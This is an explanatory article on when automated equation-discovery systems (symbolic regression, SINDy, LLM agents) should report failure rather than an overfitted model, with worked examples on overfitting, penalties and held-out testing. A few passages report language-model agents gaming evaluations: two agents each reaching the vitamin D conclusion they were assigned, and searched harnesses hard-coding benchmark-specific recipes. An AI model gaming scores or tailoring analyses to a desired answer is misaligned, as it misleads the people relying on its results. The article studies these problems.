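# Abstention in automated model discovery: when a system should report failure instead of an overfitted model

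## What automated model discovery is and what counts as failure

In automated model discovery, a computer searches for an equation, or a mechanism written as a small program, that explains a dataset. The search covers the form of the model as well as its numerical constants. The idea is about fifty years old. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025) mentions BACON, a program Langley introduced in 1977 to find relationships between variables in data. More recently, *automodel* (Virgolin, Desmond and colleagues, 2026) applied automated discovery to galaxy counts, heart function, wheat yields, traffic flow and tyres. The search sometimes fails, and a user usually cannot tell from the resulting equation alone whether it has.

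### Fitting constants and finding a form

An engineer who watches a capacitor discharge through a resistor already knows the form of the law. The voltage V falls at a rate proportional to itself, dV/dt = −V/RC, and only the number RC is unknown, which ordinary least squares can estimate. If the engineer didn't know the law, the rate might depend on V, V², sin V or the room temperature, and a person or a program would have to decide which of these belong in the equation before estimating any coefficients.

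That decision can involve several questions. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes a scientist with two populations in a tank and a nutrient feed. The scientist has to decide whether two variables are enough or an unmeasured resource explains why growth slows, and whether the populations compete directly or only through that resource. Fitting becomes a well-posed problem only after the scientist has answered such questions. *Unsatz* is a benchmark in which language models investigate simulated systems with hidden equations by running experiments within a budget. Failure is a normal result of this kind of search. The strongest of nine models, GPT 6 Astra, solved 48 of 80 systems, and the two weakest solved 17 each, although Ji and colleagues had checked that the true structure, fitted from good starting values, would pass within every budget.

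### Three kinds of system

Symbolic regression searches for a formula without fixing its form in advance, and most programs do this by imitating evolution. The program stores each formula as a tree, with operations such as + or cos at the branching points and variables and constants at the tips. It starts with a random population of trees, then repeatedly swaps branches between promising ones, alters others at random, and keeps those that score well. When it meets a stopping criterion, it returns a final solution, which, as Aldeia explains, may be the most accurate formula, the simplest, or a compromise. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a widely used open-source program that runs several populations at once in an evolve-simplify-optimize loop. Symbolic regression is NP-hard, so no known method is sure to find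 the best formula in reasonable time, and a finished run is little evidence about the formulas it didn't try.

Sparse regression starts from a candidate library, a list of terms that a person has written in advance. The best-known method is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics). It computes every term at every measurement, fits a weighted sum of the terms to the observed rate of change, and discards terms with small weights so that most weights are exactly zero. Given 1, V, V² and V³ for the discharging capacitor, it should keep only V. *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* (Li, Larrañaga et al., 2026) recommends the method because its equations are readable and it needs only modest amounts of data, but warns that short recordings, or recordings from a narrow range of starting conditions, can lead to the wrong equation.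 The method also cannot find the true equation if the library lacks one of its terms, and *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (Lou, Xu et al., 2026) points out that nobody can guarantee a complete library for an unknown system.

The newest systems are agents, language models that can run code and act on the results. An agent writes a model, uses a numerical routine to fit the constants, studies the errors and revises the model. Virgolin and colleagues wrote instructions for commercial coding agents to do this. Several sub-agents each change the model's structure in an assigned direction, refit it and record the score, and a coordinating agent compares the results and sets new directions. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes a similar loop for models of human cognition, in which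 each failed model gets one revision based on why it failed. Agents can draw on scientific knowledge that no fixed library holds, but Lou and colleagues caution that they can also produce equations that look right and contradict the observations. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), on machine learning for physics, adds that such a system can offer "a hundred plausible-looking explanations for any apparent anomaly", which a human then has to sort.

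### Residuals, noise and overfitting

Suppose a spring stretches exactly 2 cm for every kilogram, and an experimenter measures the stretch with a ruler that reads half a centimetre too high or too low. These errors are noise, meaning variation in the measurements that is unrelated to the law. The experimenter takes four readings, at 0, 1, 2 and 3 kg, and fits two models to them, a straight line and a cubic (a curve with terms up to the cube of the weight).

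| Weight (kg) | True stretch (cm) | Reading (cm) | Line (cm) | Cubic (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | none | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 5 | none | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 8 | none | 7.5 | 0.5 |

The program fits its models to the four readings, which are called the training data. A residual is the difference between an observed value and the model's value. The line leaves residuals of 0.2, −0.6, 0.6 and −0.2 cm, and the cubic leaves none, so the cubic fits the training data better. But it does worse on new data. At each of 0.5 and 2.5 kg, the cubic is off by 0.5 cm and the line by 0.2 cm. At 4 kg, the cubic predicts a stretch of 0.5 cm, when the true stretch is 8 cm. The cubic is overfitted, which means that it has fitted the noise in the training data, here the measurement errors, and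 so has a larger error on new data than on the training data.

If the experimenter takes new readings and uses them to choose between the line and the cubic, those readings are validation data. Held-out data are used in neither the search nor the choice. When many candidates are compared on the same readings, the best one wins partly by luck, so Virgolin and colleagues require a final check on evidence not used in the search. In their heart study, an agent changed one equation in a simulation of the circulation. Average error fell from 4.41% to 3.09% over the three patients used in the search, and from 5.21% to 4.84% for a fourth, held-out patient. Virgolin and colleagues call this a modest advantage. Even that may overstate the benefit, because the procedure refitted 14 constants to six measurements for every patient, including the held-out one.

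Lou and colleagues stress that residuals an analyst dismisses as measurement error may come from missing terms or from processes that the chosen variables do not capture.

### How a search can end

When a search is over, the data can stand in one of five relations to the models it tried.

- The data support one model. It predicts new observations well and its rivals do clearly worse.
- The data support several models equally. Such models are non-identifiable: different equations can generate trajectories that nobody can tell apart over a finite stretch of time, especially from noisy or incomplete measurements.
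- No member of the candidate library is adequate. Virgolin and colleagues met a case in a Montana wheat field. At 81.2% of the sites in one zone, the estimated yield fell at high rates of nitrogen fertiliser, and the standard curves, which rise and level off, cannot bend down whatever their constants.
- A variable is missing. In the tank with two populations, growth may slow because of a resource that nobody measured, and no equation in the two populations alone will account for it.
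- There is no detectable signal. The outcome does not depend, as far as the data can show, on anything the experimenter recorded.

The last of these can apply to part of a dataset. Ji and colleagues added uninformative channels to some of their systems and warned the agents that such channels might exist. These channels carried pure noise or an altered copy of another signal. Of 127 final models for those systems, 115 included an equation for at least one uninformative channel.

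Non-convergence means that the search or fitting routine ended without reaching a stable, acceptable solution. The result is evidence more about the computation than about the data, so a good model can look like a bad one. After 490 failed investigations, Ji and colleagues fitted the true equations to the data each agent had obtained. In 180 cases, the true equations passed the final tests only if the fitting routine started from the true constants rather than from random values.

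Suppose a program that always prints its best-scoring equation is given the four spring readings and a library of 1, w, w² and w³, where w is the weight. Exactly one combination of these terms passes through any four readings at different weights. The program therefore prints an equation with zero training error whether the spring follows a straight line, other formulas would fit equally well, the true law includes a term outside the library, the room warmed up between readings and changed the spring, or the numbers came from rolling dice. If the routine stops early, the program prints whatever equation it had reached, with a somewhat larger error. The user gets a formula and a score in all six cases.

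Real datasets have more points than the library has terms, so the error seldom reaches zero, but the output has the same form. PySR's introductory guide, *Discover Mathematical Laws from Data*, gives an example with 100 points computed from 2.5382 cos(x₃) + x₀² − 0.5. PySR prints a table of six equations in order of complexity, with the error of each and an arrow marking the selected one. The run may end because it has completed its iterations, run out of time or found an equation that meets a preset condition, or because the user pressed "q". According to PySR's *Features and Options*, the program saves its equations after every iteration and by default selects one based on a mix of accuracy and complexity. The table doesn't show why the search ended or whether any of the equations is good enough. A practised reader can still learn something from how the error falls. Here it drops from 3.36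 to 1.37 when the cosine is added and to 0.25 when the cosine gets its coefficient. A long, slow decline would be grounds for suspicion.

Benchmarks reinforce the habit of always returning a model. Cava Lab's *Contribution Guide* for SRBench, a large benchmark of symbolic regression, requires every method to supply a function that returns its final model as a string. *Unsatz* counts submitting nothing as a failure, just like submitting a wrong model.

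Some systems report more than a fitted model. *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models* (Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2014) describes an early one that wrote a report in English about each dataset. For four centuries of solar measurements, it listed eight components, with a warning that those after the fifth might be short-term trends, noise or "artefacts of the model or search procedure". *AutoSR* (2026) uses its ranking only to decide which equation comes first in the report, and keeps the competitive alternatives with their evidence. In cosmology, the pipeline in *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman Alpha Forest Emulator* (2026) labels each fit faithful or unfaithful, and if it finds no valid equation, it runs PySR again from a new random seed. A new seed can help if the search stopped too early, but not if the library lacks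 the right term.

### Abstaining on a prediction and abstaining on a model

Abstention here means deliberately returning no model. A more familiar kind of refusal applies to single predictions. A program that reads X-rays may decline to classify one blurred image and pass it to a radiologist, but its model stays in use. With the spring, someone might accept the straight line but decline to predict the stretch under a 50 kg load, where the metal may deform. Abstaining on the model would mean concluding that the four readings don't support any equation, and returning none.

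The two decisions need different evidence. Doubt about a single prediction normally starts from an accepted model whose error band is wide at that point, or whose training data lie far from the input. Doubt about the model concerns its form, and error bands that assume the form is correct cannot resolve it. The cubic leaves no residuals from which to estimate its error. Refusing a model also gives up every prediction it would have made. Coverage, the share of problems on which a system gives an answer, is then counted in whole datasets.

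A wrong equation, however, can do damage. A wrong forecast misleads the people who rely on it, but the next measurement reveals the error. People who take an equation for a mechanism use it to decide what to change in a system, to predict conditions that nobody has tried, and to build further models. One agent in *Unsatz*, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, revised its model of an ecological system and cut the training error by 76%, but its error on the hidden tests rose from 0.29 to 126, on a scale where 1 is roughly the size of the system's own variation. At the lowest feed rate, the revised equation for the second population, b, was db/dt = −0.427b + 0.441b², which means that a population below 0.97 dies out and one above it grows without limit. In the agent's low-feed experiments, b never reached 0.97, so no data contradicted the equation. An ecologist who took it for a mechanism would manage the tank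 around a critical population size that is an accident of the fit.

A model can also predict well but misrepresent the mechanism. In a preliminary run on one heart patient, an agent working under Virgolin and colleagues' instructions proposed a new coefficient for the right ventricle, and an audit found that it merely rescaled a constant already in the simulation. The predictions were harmless because the old model could have made the same ones, but publishing the coefficient as new physiology would have been harmful. In *Unsatz*, GPT 6 Astra solved one ecological system with a program that was wrong about which population depletes which resource. Of the 230 final programs that passed the tests, 224 had different terms from the true program. Many of these may be other ways of writing nearly the same behaviour, but 25 of the programs had a different number of hidden quantities. Someone who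 needs only forecasts can accept such differences, so whether a system should abstain depends partly on how the reader will use the equation.

It is harder to establish how much a wrong mechanism damages later work. Ji and colleagues gave new agents a related system and the program from an earlier investigation. When the earlier investigation had failed, the agents solved the related system in 1 of 29 studies. Agents that started with no program solved 2 of the same 29, and agents given the true program solved 7 of 30. The faulty programs did not help, but the counts are too small to show that they were worse than no program.

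## How a search that must return something ends in an overfitted model

A search that must return a model returns the candidate with the best score, but a score can improve for reasons unrelated to the system under study. Extra terms let a model fit the noise, and trying many candidates makes it likely that one of them matches the noise by chance. Both can happen in the same run, and they need different remedies, because a penalty on long equations does little to rule out a short equation that matches by chance.

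### Extra terms

Suppose an experimenter takes 30 readings of pure noise, with mean zero and variance σ², and fits a weighted sum of 15 predictors to them. The predictors are independent Gaussian random numbers unrelated to the readings. The correct model has no terms, and its mean squared error is σ² on any data.

Least squares chooses the weights that make the squared residuals as small as possible. With n readings and p predictors, it can cancel the noise completely in p of the n independent directions in which the readings can vary, and it cannot touch the other n − p. The expected training error is therefore

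σ² × (n − p)/n = σ² × 15/30 = 0.5σ².

On new readings, the weights do harm. Every weight should be zero, but the noise has pushed each one away from zero, and these mistakes add to the noise in the new reading. The expected error on new data is

σ² × (1 + p/(n − p − 1)) = σ² × (1 + 15/14) ≈ 2.07σ².

The model appears to explain half the variance but actually doubles the error. This gap between apparent and actual performance widens quickly as the number of predictors p approaches the sample size n, because the predictors nearly duplicate one another over the sample and the weights become very large.

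| Useless predictors (30 readings) | Expected training error (σ²) | Expected error on new data (σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.21 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 2.07 |
| 25 | 0.17 | 7.25 |
| 28 | 0.07 | 29.00 |

The same formulas hold if some of the 15 predictors do matter, as long as the true law is a weighted sum the fit can form. The training error falls with each row of the table, so a program that ranks models by training error will always choose the longest model.

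### Many candidates

Now suppose the equation may have only one term, but the program can choose it from 1,000 candidates, all of them pure noise. There are 20 readings. The program computes the correlation r between each candidate and the readings and keeps the candidate with the strongest correlation. The square of that r is the share of the variance in the readings that a straight line in the chosen candidate appears to explain.

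For one unconnected candidate, the quantity r√(n − 2)/√(1 − r²) follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 = 18 degrees of freedom. The chance of a correlation stronger than 0.69, positive or negative, is about 1 in 1,300. If q is that chance and the program tries M independent candidates, the chance that at least one of them does so well is

1 − (1 − q)^M = 1 − (1 − 1/1,300)^1,000,

or slightly more than a half. The best of 1,000 useless candidates therefore typically has a correlation of about 0.7 and appears to explain nearly half the variance. On new readings, its correlation is zero on average.

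The result depends strongly on the amount of data. With 100 readings, the best of 1,000 candidates reaches a correlation of only about 0.33, which explains 11% of the variance. With 20 readings and a million candidates, the best reaches about 0.87, which explains three quarters. A genetic search can easily score a million formulas. Many are near-copies, so the effective number is smaller, but nobody usually knows by how much.

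The winning equation has one term, so a reader who distrusts only long equations would accept it. Only data held out from the selection can reveal that it is overfitted, because picking the best of 1,000 candidates on 20 validation readings would repeat the problem.

### How SINDy chooses its terms

Sparse regression is meant to keep extra terms from accumulating. *Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced SINDy with an algorithm called sequential thresholded least squares. After the program computes each term in the library as a column of numbers, the algorithm selects terms in three steps.

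1. Use least squares to find the weights with which the columns best add up to the rate of change. Almost all the weights come out different from zero.
2. Set every weight smaller than a threshold λ to zero.
3. Refit the remaining terms and go back to step 2, until the set of remaining terms stops changing.

The published code simply repeats the last two steps ten times. A term that drops out never comes back.

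This works very well when the library contains the right terms and the data are good. Brunton and colleagues tried it on the Lorenz system, a chaotic model of convection whose three equations contain seven terms in total. The library held all 56 products of the three variables up to the fifth degree. The algorithm found the correct seven terms, with coefficients within 0.03% of the true values.

Li and colleagues explain that a threshold λ that is too high removes real terms, while one that is too low keeps terms that fit the noise. Brunton and colleagues suggest choosing λ with test data and looking for the "elbow", the point beyond which further terms add little accuracy.

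Even a well-chosen threshold can remove the wrong term. If two columns are nearly proportional over the recorded data, least squares cannot reliably determine which of them should get the weight. *Information theory and discriminative sampling for model discovery* (2025) points out that noise can then give a false term a larger weight than a true one, so that thresholding deletes the true term and keeps the false one. The paper estimates that the probability of this mistake rises with the noise and with the library's condition number (a measure of how strongly the fit amplifies small errors), and falls as the weakest true coefficient gets larger. Adding terms to a library tends to raise its condition number, which can make the mistake more likely.

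### When the right term is missing

None of these steps checks whether the library can describe the system. If the true term is missing from the library, least squares approximates it with whatever columns resemble it over the recorded data.

A pendulum is a simple case. In suitable units, its angular acceleration is −sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical. Suppose that the library has powers of θ but no sine. As de Silva, Champion and colleagues explain in *PySINDy* (2020), a description of the method's main software package, SINDy with a polynomial library can recover the first few terms of a function's Taylor series, which for −sin θ are

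−θ + θ³/6 − θ⁵/120.

For swings of up to one radian (57 degrees), this differs from −sin θ by no more than 0.0002, so a test on similar swings would not reveal the error. At 5 radians, when the pendulum has gone over the top, the three terms sum to −10.2, while the true value is +0.96. The three terms replace the missing sine term, but their sum is useful only near the data.

When the data are noisy or the missing term is harder to approximate, the fit replaces that term with a combination of more columns, often with large weights of opposite sign that nearly cancel. Thresholding doesn't remove these columns because none of their weights is small.

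The developers of SINDy treat a dense model as a warning sign. De Silva and colleagues write that when the library cannot represent the dynamics with a few terms, the search usually returns a model that has many active terms, often with weights of very different sizes, and still has a large error. The wrong variables can have the same effect. If a camera records the pendulum's horizontal and vertical position, the law looks complicated, so Li and colleagues recommend converting the positions to an angle before the search. The 2015 paper by Brunton and colleagues lists the choice of functions as an open problem and suggests that a change of coordinates might make the equations sparser, but it does not offer a dense result as a test for a bad library.

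*Ensemble-SINDy*, a later version of the method that combines many fits, recommends that a user who sees the sign start with simple terms and enlarge the library until the models are sparse and accurate. That is reasonable advice if such a library exists, but otherwise the procedure has no end, and every enlargement is another chance to fit the noise. Brunton and colleagues propose adding higher powers step by step until the algorithm "either converges or diverges", which at least allows for failure.

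A sparse result, however, is weak evidence that the library or the data were adequate. Brunton and colleagues also modelled the swirling wake behind a cylinder, using three variables x, y and z. The correct equations contain products of two variables, such as xz. Once the wake has settled into its regular oscillation, z is close to x² + y², so xz is nearly equal to the cubic expression x(x² + y²). When the training data left out the approach to that oscillation, SINDy returned a compact model with cubic terms that incorrectly described how the wake reaches the oscillation.

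*Discovery of Physics from Data* (de Silva, Higdon and colleagues, 2019) shows the same difficulty with real measurements. The team analysed videos of ten balls, each dropped twice from a bridge about 35 metres high. The library contained powers and products of height and velocity up to the third degree. When they fitted each ball separately, most of the equations included a spurious force that depended on height. Two others had only a constant acceleration and no air resistance. When the team required all the balls to share the same terms, the height terms disappeared, leaving a constant and a drag proportional to velocity.

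That is a clear improvement, but most of the readings came from speeds at which drag grows roughly with the square of velocity. In simulations with a more realistic drag law, which contained fractions that the library lacked, both versions of SINDy reported drag proportional to velocity. Neither found a squared term, however many measurements it had. Because a single, physically plausible term replaced the missing ones, a reader looking for many weak terms would have seen nothing wrong.

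De Silva and colleagues also set a low threshold on purpose to produce an overfitted model for each ball. Within the recorded fall of about three seconds, these models did about as well as the simpler ones. Testing them on each ball's other drop, under the same conditions, barely revealed the overfitting, as their errors in predicting the ball's height after 2.8 seconds were only slightly larger. The difference was obvious when the researchers ran the equations forward to 15 seconds, because the overfitted model's prediction for the golf ball was diverging toward minus infinity after about seven.

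### Bloat in genetic programming

Genetic programming, the evolutionary search behind most symbolic regression, has no fixed library to limit the length of a formula, and its formulas tend to grow during a run. Researchers call this growth bloat when it brings no matching gain on new data. Some of the growth has no effect on predictions. For example, x + (0.3x − 0.3x) has more parts than x but makes the same predictions. Bloat has four main explanations, which are compatible with one another.

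- **Protection from damage.** Most random swaps of branches make a good formula worse. If a large part of the formula has no effect, a swap will probably land there, and the offspring will score as well as its parent.
- **Removal bias.** A swap is harmless if the branch it removes lies inside an inert part, which limits how big that branch can be. The branch that replaces it can be any size. Offspring that keep their parent's score are therefore larger on average.
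- **The number of long formulas.** Any short formula has a great many longer equivalents. Once improvements become rare, random changes among equally good formulas drift towards the long ones.
- **Crossover bias.** Swapping branches between two formulas doesn't change their average size, but it produces many very small formulas. These fit badly and die out, so the survivors are larger than average.

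How much each contributes is unclear and probably depends on the problem and the program's settings. All four can operate on noiseless data. Noisy data add a more direct cause, because a new term with a fitted constant almost always lowers the training error a little, and selection favors lower error. Terms that fit noise also change the formula's predictions, whereas inert parts only waste computing time and make the formula hard to read.

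Simplifying formulas during the run mainly removes redundant parts. Aldeia developed a method that stores the predictions of sub-formulas in a table and uses the table to find shorter ones with nearly the same predictions. The resulting models were simpler and more accurate. But the method cannot detect a term that fits noise if removing the term changes the predictions on the training data.

### Penalties for complexity

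The usual remedy is to weigh a formula's accuracy against its length. A program can add a penalty to the error for each term or constant. Or it can keep the most accurate formula of each size and let the user or a rule choose one. These formulas form an accuracy-complexity front, also called a Pareto front.

One common penalty is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, uses it in an agent that proposes models with a language model and chooses experiments to tell them apart. In its simplest form,

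BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + C ln n,

where n is the number of observations, RSS is the sum of the squared residuals and C is the number of fitted constants. Lower is better. The two examples of pure noise show what this penalty can and cannot do.

With 15 useless predictors and 30 readings, halving the error lowers the first part of BIC by 30 ln 2, or about 21. The 15 extra constants add 15 ln 30, or about 51. BIC therefore rises by about 30, and choosing the model with the lower BIC correctly selects the one with no predictors.

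For the best of 1,000 candidates on 20 readings, the first part falls by about 13 and the single extra constant adds only ln 20, or about 3, so BIC falls by about 10. Murphy converts BIC into model weights by taking e to the power of −BIC/2, which gives the useless candidate about 150 times the weight of the correct model. BIC includes a penalty for the constants in the winning candidate but none for the number of candidates tried. Adding 2 ln 1,000, or about 14, for the choice among 1,000 candidates would make the correct model score better, and methods based on description length add a penalty of this kind.

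Another limit of penalties is that most measure a formula's length, which is a rough guide to its flexibility. The formula a sin(bx) has two constants, but if the readings lie at irregularly spaced values of x, some choice of a and b will bring the curve arbitrarily close to all of them, while it oscillates wildly in between.

A penalty also cannot separate weak true terms from false ones. In simulations of the falling balls, de Silva and colleagues added a drag term of about 0.1v², which visibly changed the trajectory. SINDy left it out even when the data had no noise. A threshold low enough to include the term also let in spurious ones. With the real data, they set the threshold by hand, because higher values gave models with one term or none and lower values gave models with a great many.

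A Pareto front compares the search's formulas only with each other, so it can have an elbow even if all of them are bad.

### A selector that compared different kinds of score

Overfitting can also enter after the search, when a program chooses among finished candidates. Murphy found a case in LLM-AutoSciLab, an agent that combines a language model with PySR, while comparing it with the new agent. The task was to find the rate law of a simulated enzyme reaction with seven inputs: four concentrations, the amount of enzyme, the temperature and the pH. The agent could make a fixed number of measurements, and at ten measurements its error on new conditions rose sharply.

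The cause was the selector, the part of the program that picks the final law. It favoured power laws in all seven variables, which raise each input to its own power and multiply the results. Such a law has eight constants (seven powers and a multiplier), almost as many as the ten measurements. By the formula for extra terms, eight constants fitted to ten readings of pure noise leave only a fifth of the variance unexplained. The selector compared the power laws' training scores with the other candidates' validation scores.

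Murphy changed the code to rank every candidate on the same validation data. The error at ten measurements fell about ninefold, and the results at other sample sizes did not change. A smaller spike remained, as expected when laws are compared on a validation set drawn from ten measurements. The fault doesn't appear at the larger sample sizes in the system's original paper, which may be why nobody had noticed it. This is one fault in one system, but the finding is credible, partly because the correction strengthened a competitor of Murphy's own agent.

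With 15 measurements of one reaction, LLM-AutoSciLab returned an odd power law. It raised temperature to the power 25.8 and used a multiplier of 1.49 × 10⁻⁶⁹, mostly to cancel that term. The true law contained an exponential function of temperature, which a very steep power can imitate over a narrow range. Doubling the enzyme doubles the rate in the true law but raises it by less than 5% in the fitted one. The fitted rate was also about 17 times as high at pH 8 as at pH 4, although the true rate did not depend on pH. The fitted law's error was 0.75 on a logarithmic scale on which a law needed less than 0.05 to pass.

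Comparing candidates on equal terms would not have helped a search that had no good candidate, but it does remove an advantage unrelated to the reaction. Training scores are misleading even between versions of one model. In *Unsatz*, a final model that was worse than an earlier one often had the lower training error.

### Why large networks can fit noise and still predict well

Very large neural networks seem to contradict much of this. A network with more parameters than training examples can fit every example, noise included, and still predict new ones well, which statisticians call benign overfitting. They also describe double descent, in which the error on new data rises as the number of parameters approaches the number of observations, then falls again as the model grows further. This raises the question of why an equation finder should worry about fitting noise.

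The 30 readings of pure noise can reproduce the pattern. Once there are more predictors than readings, infinitely many sets of weights fit the readings exactly. Suppose that the program picks the set whose squares have the smallest sum, which is also where gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, ends up in this problem if it starts from zero. The expected error on new data is then

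σ² × (1 + n/(p − n − 1)).

This gives 2.03σ² for 60 predictors, 1.11σ² for 300 and 1.01σ² for 3,000. The training error is zero in all three cases. With 3,000 predictors, the fit spreads the noise over so many tiny weights that their effects nearly cancel on a new reading.

The overfitted model did no harm in this example, but there was also nothing to predict. Suppose instead that one of the 3,000 predictors has a true weight of 2. The same rule shrinks that weight, on average, to 30/3,000 of its value, or 0.02, so the model misses almost all of the signal. If that predictor varied 100 times as strongly as the others, the rule would recover about 99% of its weight. Benign overfitting therefore needs a signal that lies in a few directions in which the inputs vary strongly, a very large number of directions in which they vary weakly to absorb the noise, and a fitting method that keeps the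 weights small. The new data must also come from the same distribution as the old. Real networks meet these conditions only approximately, and noise in their training data often reduces their accuracy somewhat.

An equation finder usually works with fewer terms than readings, such as 15 terms for 30 readings. This puts it before the double-descent peak, where every useless term makes predictions worse. Sequential thresholding also deletes small weights and keeps large ones, so it cannot spread the noise thinly over thousands of terms.

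Even when overfitting is benign, the fitted model is no use as a law. In the favourable case with 3,000 predictors, one weight is nearly right and the other 2,999 are noise. The predictions are good because the false terms cancel one another, so anyone who read the terms as causes would be wrong about almost all of them. The cancellation also depends on new inputs resembling the old ones. If an experimenter pushed one irrelevant predictor far outside its usual range, the prediction would change even though the system had not. A user who only needs forecasts within the range of the data can do without an equation, and a large network may still be the better tool for that purpose.

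## Setting the standard a model must meet before the search starts

People who choose a pass mark after seeing the results can usually find one that their equation meets. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two language-model agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. One had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other had to find no link. Both could vary the sample, the weighting and the adjustments, as long as an epidemiologist could defend their choices. The first agent reported that an extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (p = 0.0006), while the second reported a score 0.005 points higher (p = 0.855).

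These results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's 95% interval (−0.05 to +0.06) includes the first agent's estimate. But someone who saw only one report would have drawn the conclusion its agent had set out to reach. Fixing the analysis in advance would have removed the choices that made this possible.

### The order of decisions

Suppose a laboratory has grown a bacterium in 60 flasks at temperatures from 15 to 40 °C and wants an equation for the growth. The team should take six steps in this order.

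1. **Name the simplest rival.** With no theory to go on, the rival is a constant. Here it is the logistic equation, an existing formula in which growth slows as the population approaches a ceiling.
2. **Lock away held-out data.** The team sets aside ten flasks at random. It sets aside whole flasks because readings from one flask tend to share errors.
3. **Add an extrapolation test.** The team also keeps back every flask above 35 °C, so that the search sees only cooler ones.
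4. **Fix the complexity penalty.** This settles how much better a longer equation must fit to be preferred.
5. **Fix the pass mark.** The team writes down by how much the winner must beat the rival on each test, and what it will report if the winner falls short.
6. **Search.** The team keeps a record of every run, including the ones it abandons.

### Why the rival needs its own comparison

A search program may be unable to select the simplest model. In *Bayesian symbolic regression*, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025) generated readings from a constant, 31, plus random noise. They ran PySR with its default settings on sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 readings at four noise levels. It returned something more complicated than a constant every time, even with 1,000 readings and very little noise. They attribute this to the rule that picks an equation from the accuracy-complexity front by looking for an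 elbow. A constant can never be an elbow because the front contains no simpler formula to compare it with.

Guimerà and Sales-Pardo's own program, the Bayesian machine scientist, returned the constant in every case. They compared it with PySR on its default settings. A PySR user could avoid the fault by separately checking the selected model against a constant, but a system meant to abstain needs that check in its code.

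A constant prediction is too weak a baseline when a good formula already exists. Any S-shaped curve fits bacterial growth better than a constant does. In *Integral Bayesian symbolic regression for optimal discovery of governing equations*, Cabanas-Tirapu, Cobo-Lopez and colleagues (2025) therefore compared their discovered growth equations with the logistic and Gompertz models that microbiologists normally use, and found that the new equations performed significantly better. For a fair comparison, the parameters of the established models must be fitted to the same data as those of the new equations.

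### How repeated looks spoil held-out data

A held-out score is a fair estimate only if the model does not depend on the held-out data. When someone changes the model after seeing the score, information about that data, including its noise, passes into the next model.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a label of +1 or −1, all random, so no rule could predict more than 50% of new labels. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training and held-out data, then let the 500 strongest vote on each label. The vote was over 63% accurate on the same held-out data, because the analyst had already used that data to select attributes that happened to match the noise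 in its labels.

Their remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. For each model, it compares the training score with the held-out score. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. In the simulation, this prevented the overfitting.

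The same reasoning leads to a simpler rule for small datasets. The team sees only whether each candidate passes or fails the held-out check, and the search ends at the first pass. Until then, the team has learned from the held-out data only that every earlier candidate failed. If a useless model has at most a 1% chance of passing, five checks give at most a 5% chance of a false pass, however the team chooses its next candidate. This guarantee no longer holds if the team also sees the scores.

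In practice, reusing a validation set often does less harm than the theory allows. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had language-model agents improve machine-learning models on eight tasks for up to several hundred rounds. The agents saw only a validation score, and the validation and held-out scores stayed close throughout. The agents overfitted when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. The validation result was then more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

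However, each task had at least 5,000 validation examples, far more than most searches for an equation can set aside for validation. Bertran and colleagues also tested agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best. These agents did as well as those that saw scores, and restricting feedback in this way limits how far measured accuracy can be from true accuracy. With 5,000 examples and 50 queries, the measured accuracy of the seventh improvement is within 4.7 percentage points of the true accuracy, at 95% confidence. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so with 50 examples it would be 47 points, too wide to be useful.

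Small held-out sets also measure improvement only roughly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, reports that one round of optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. It defends this as evidence of generalisation, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of two. The paper's other held-out sets contained four to eight cases, and it recommends not having one when there are fewer than 20 cases in total. With so little data, a team has to rely more on the complexity penalty and on null runs.

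### Choosing an extrapolation test

Held-out data from the same source cannot reveal a flaw that all the data share. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) gives an example from automated searches for better harnesses, the code around a language model that controls how it works on a task. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the gains were nearly as large on the test set as on the search set, even though the researchers had withheld several types of task. But on average 89% of the gain came from overfitting. Some harnesses had hard-coded recipes that exploited the way the benchmark constructs its tasks, and the test tasks had the same weakness.

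The usual way to test whether an equation extrapolates is to hold out data from one end of an input's range, or to run the equation for longer than the recordings lasted, as de Silva and colleagues did with the falling golf ball.

Holding back the extremes for testing can make the law harder to find, because they often contain the best evidence about its form. *Causal discovery from Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà, Cohrs and colleagues, 2026) simulated a two-variable system subject to random shocks. When the shocks were small, the first variable stayed within a narrow range, and the program found a formula that was accurate there but was not the true one. With shocks ten times as large, the variable covered a wider range and the program recovered the true formula exactly. If new experiments are possible, it is therefore better to search on the full range and then collect test data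 beyond it.

The test should cover the conditions in which people will use the equation, and it need not go beyond them.

### Description length

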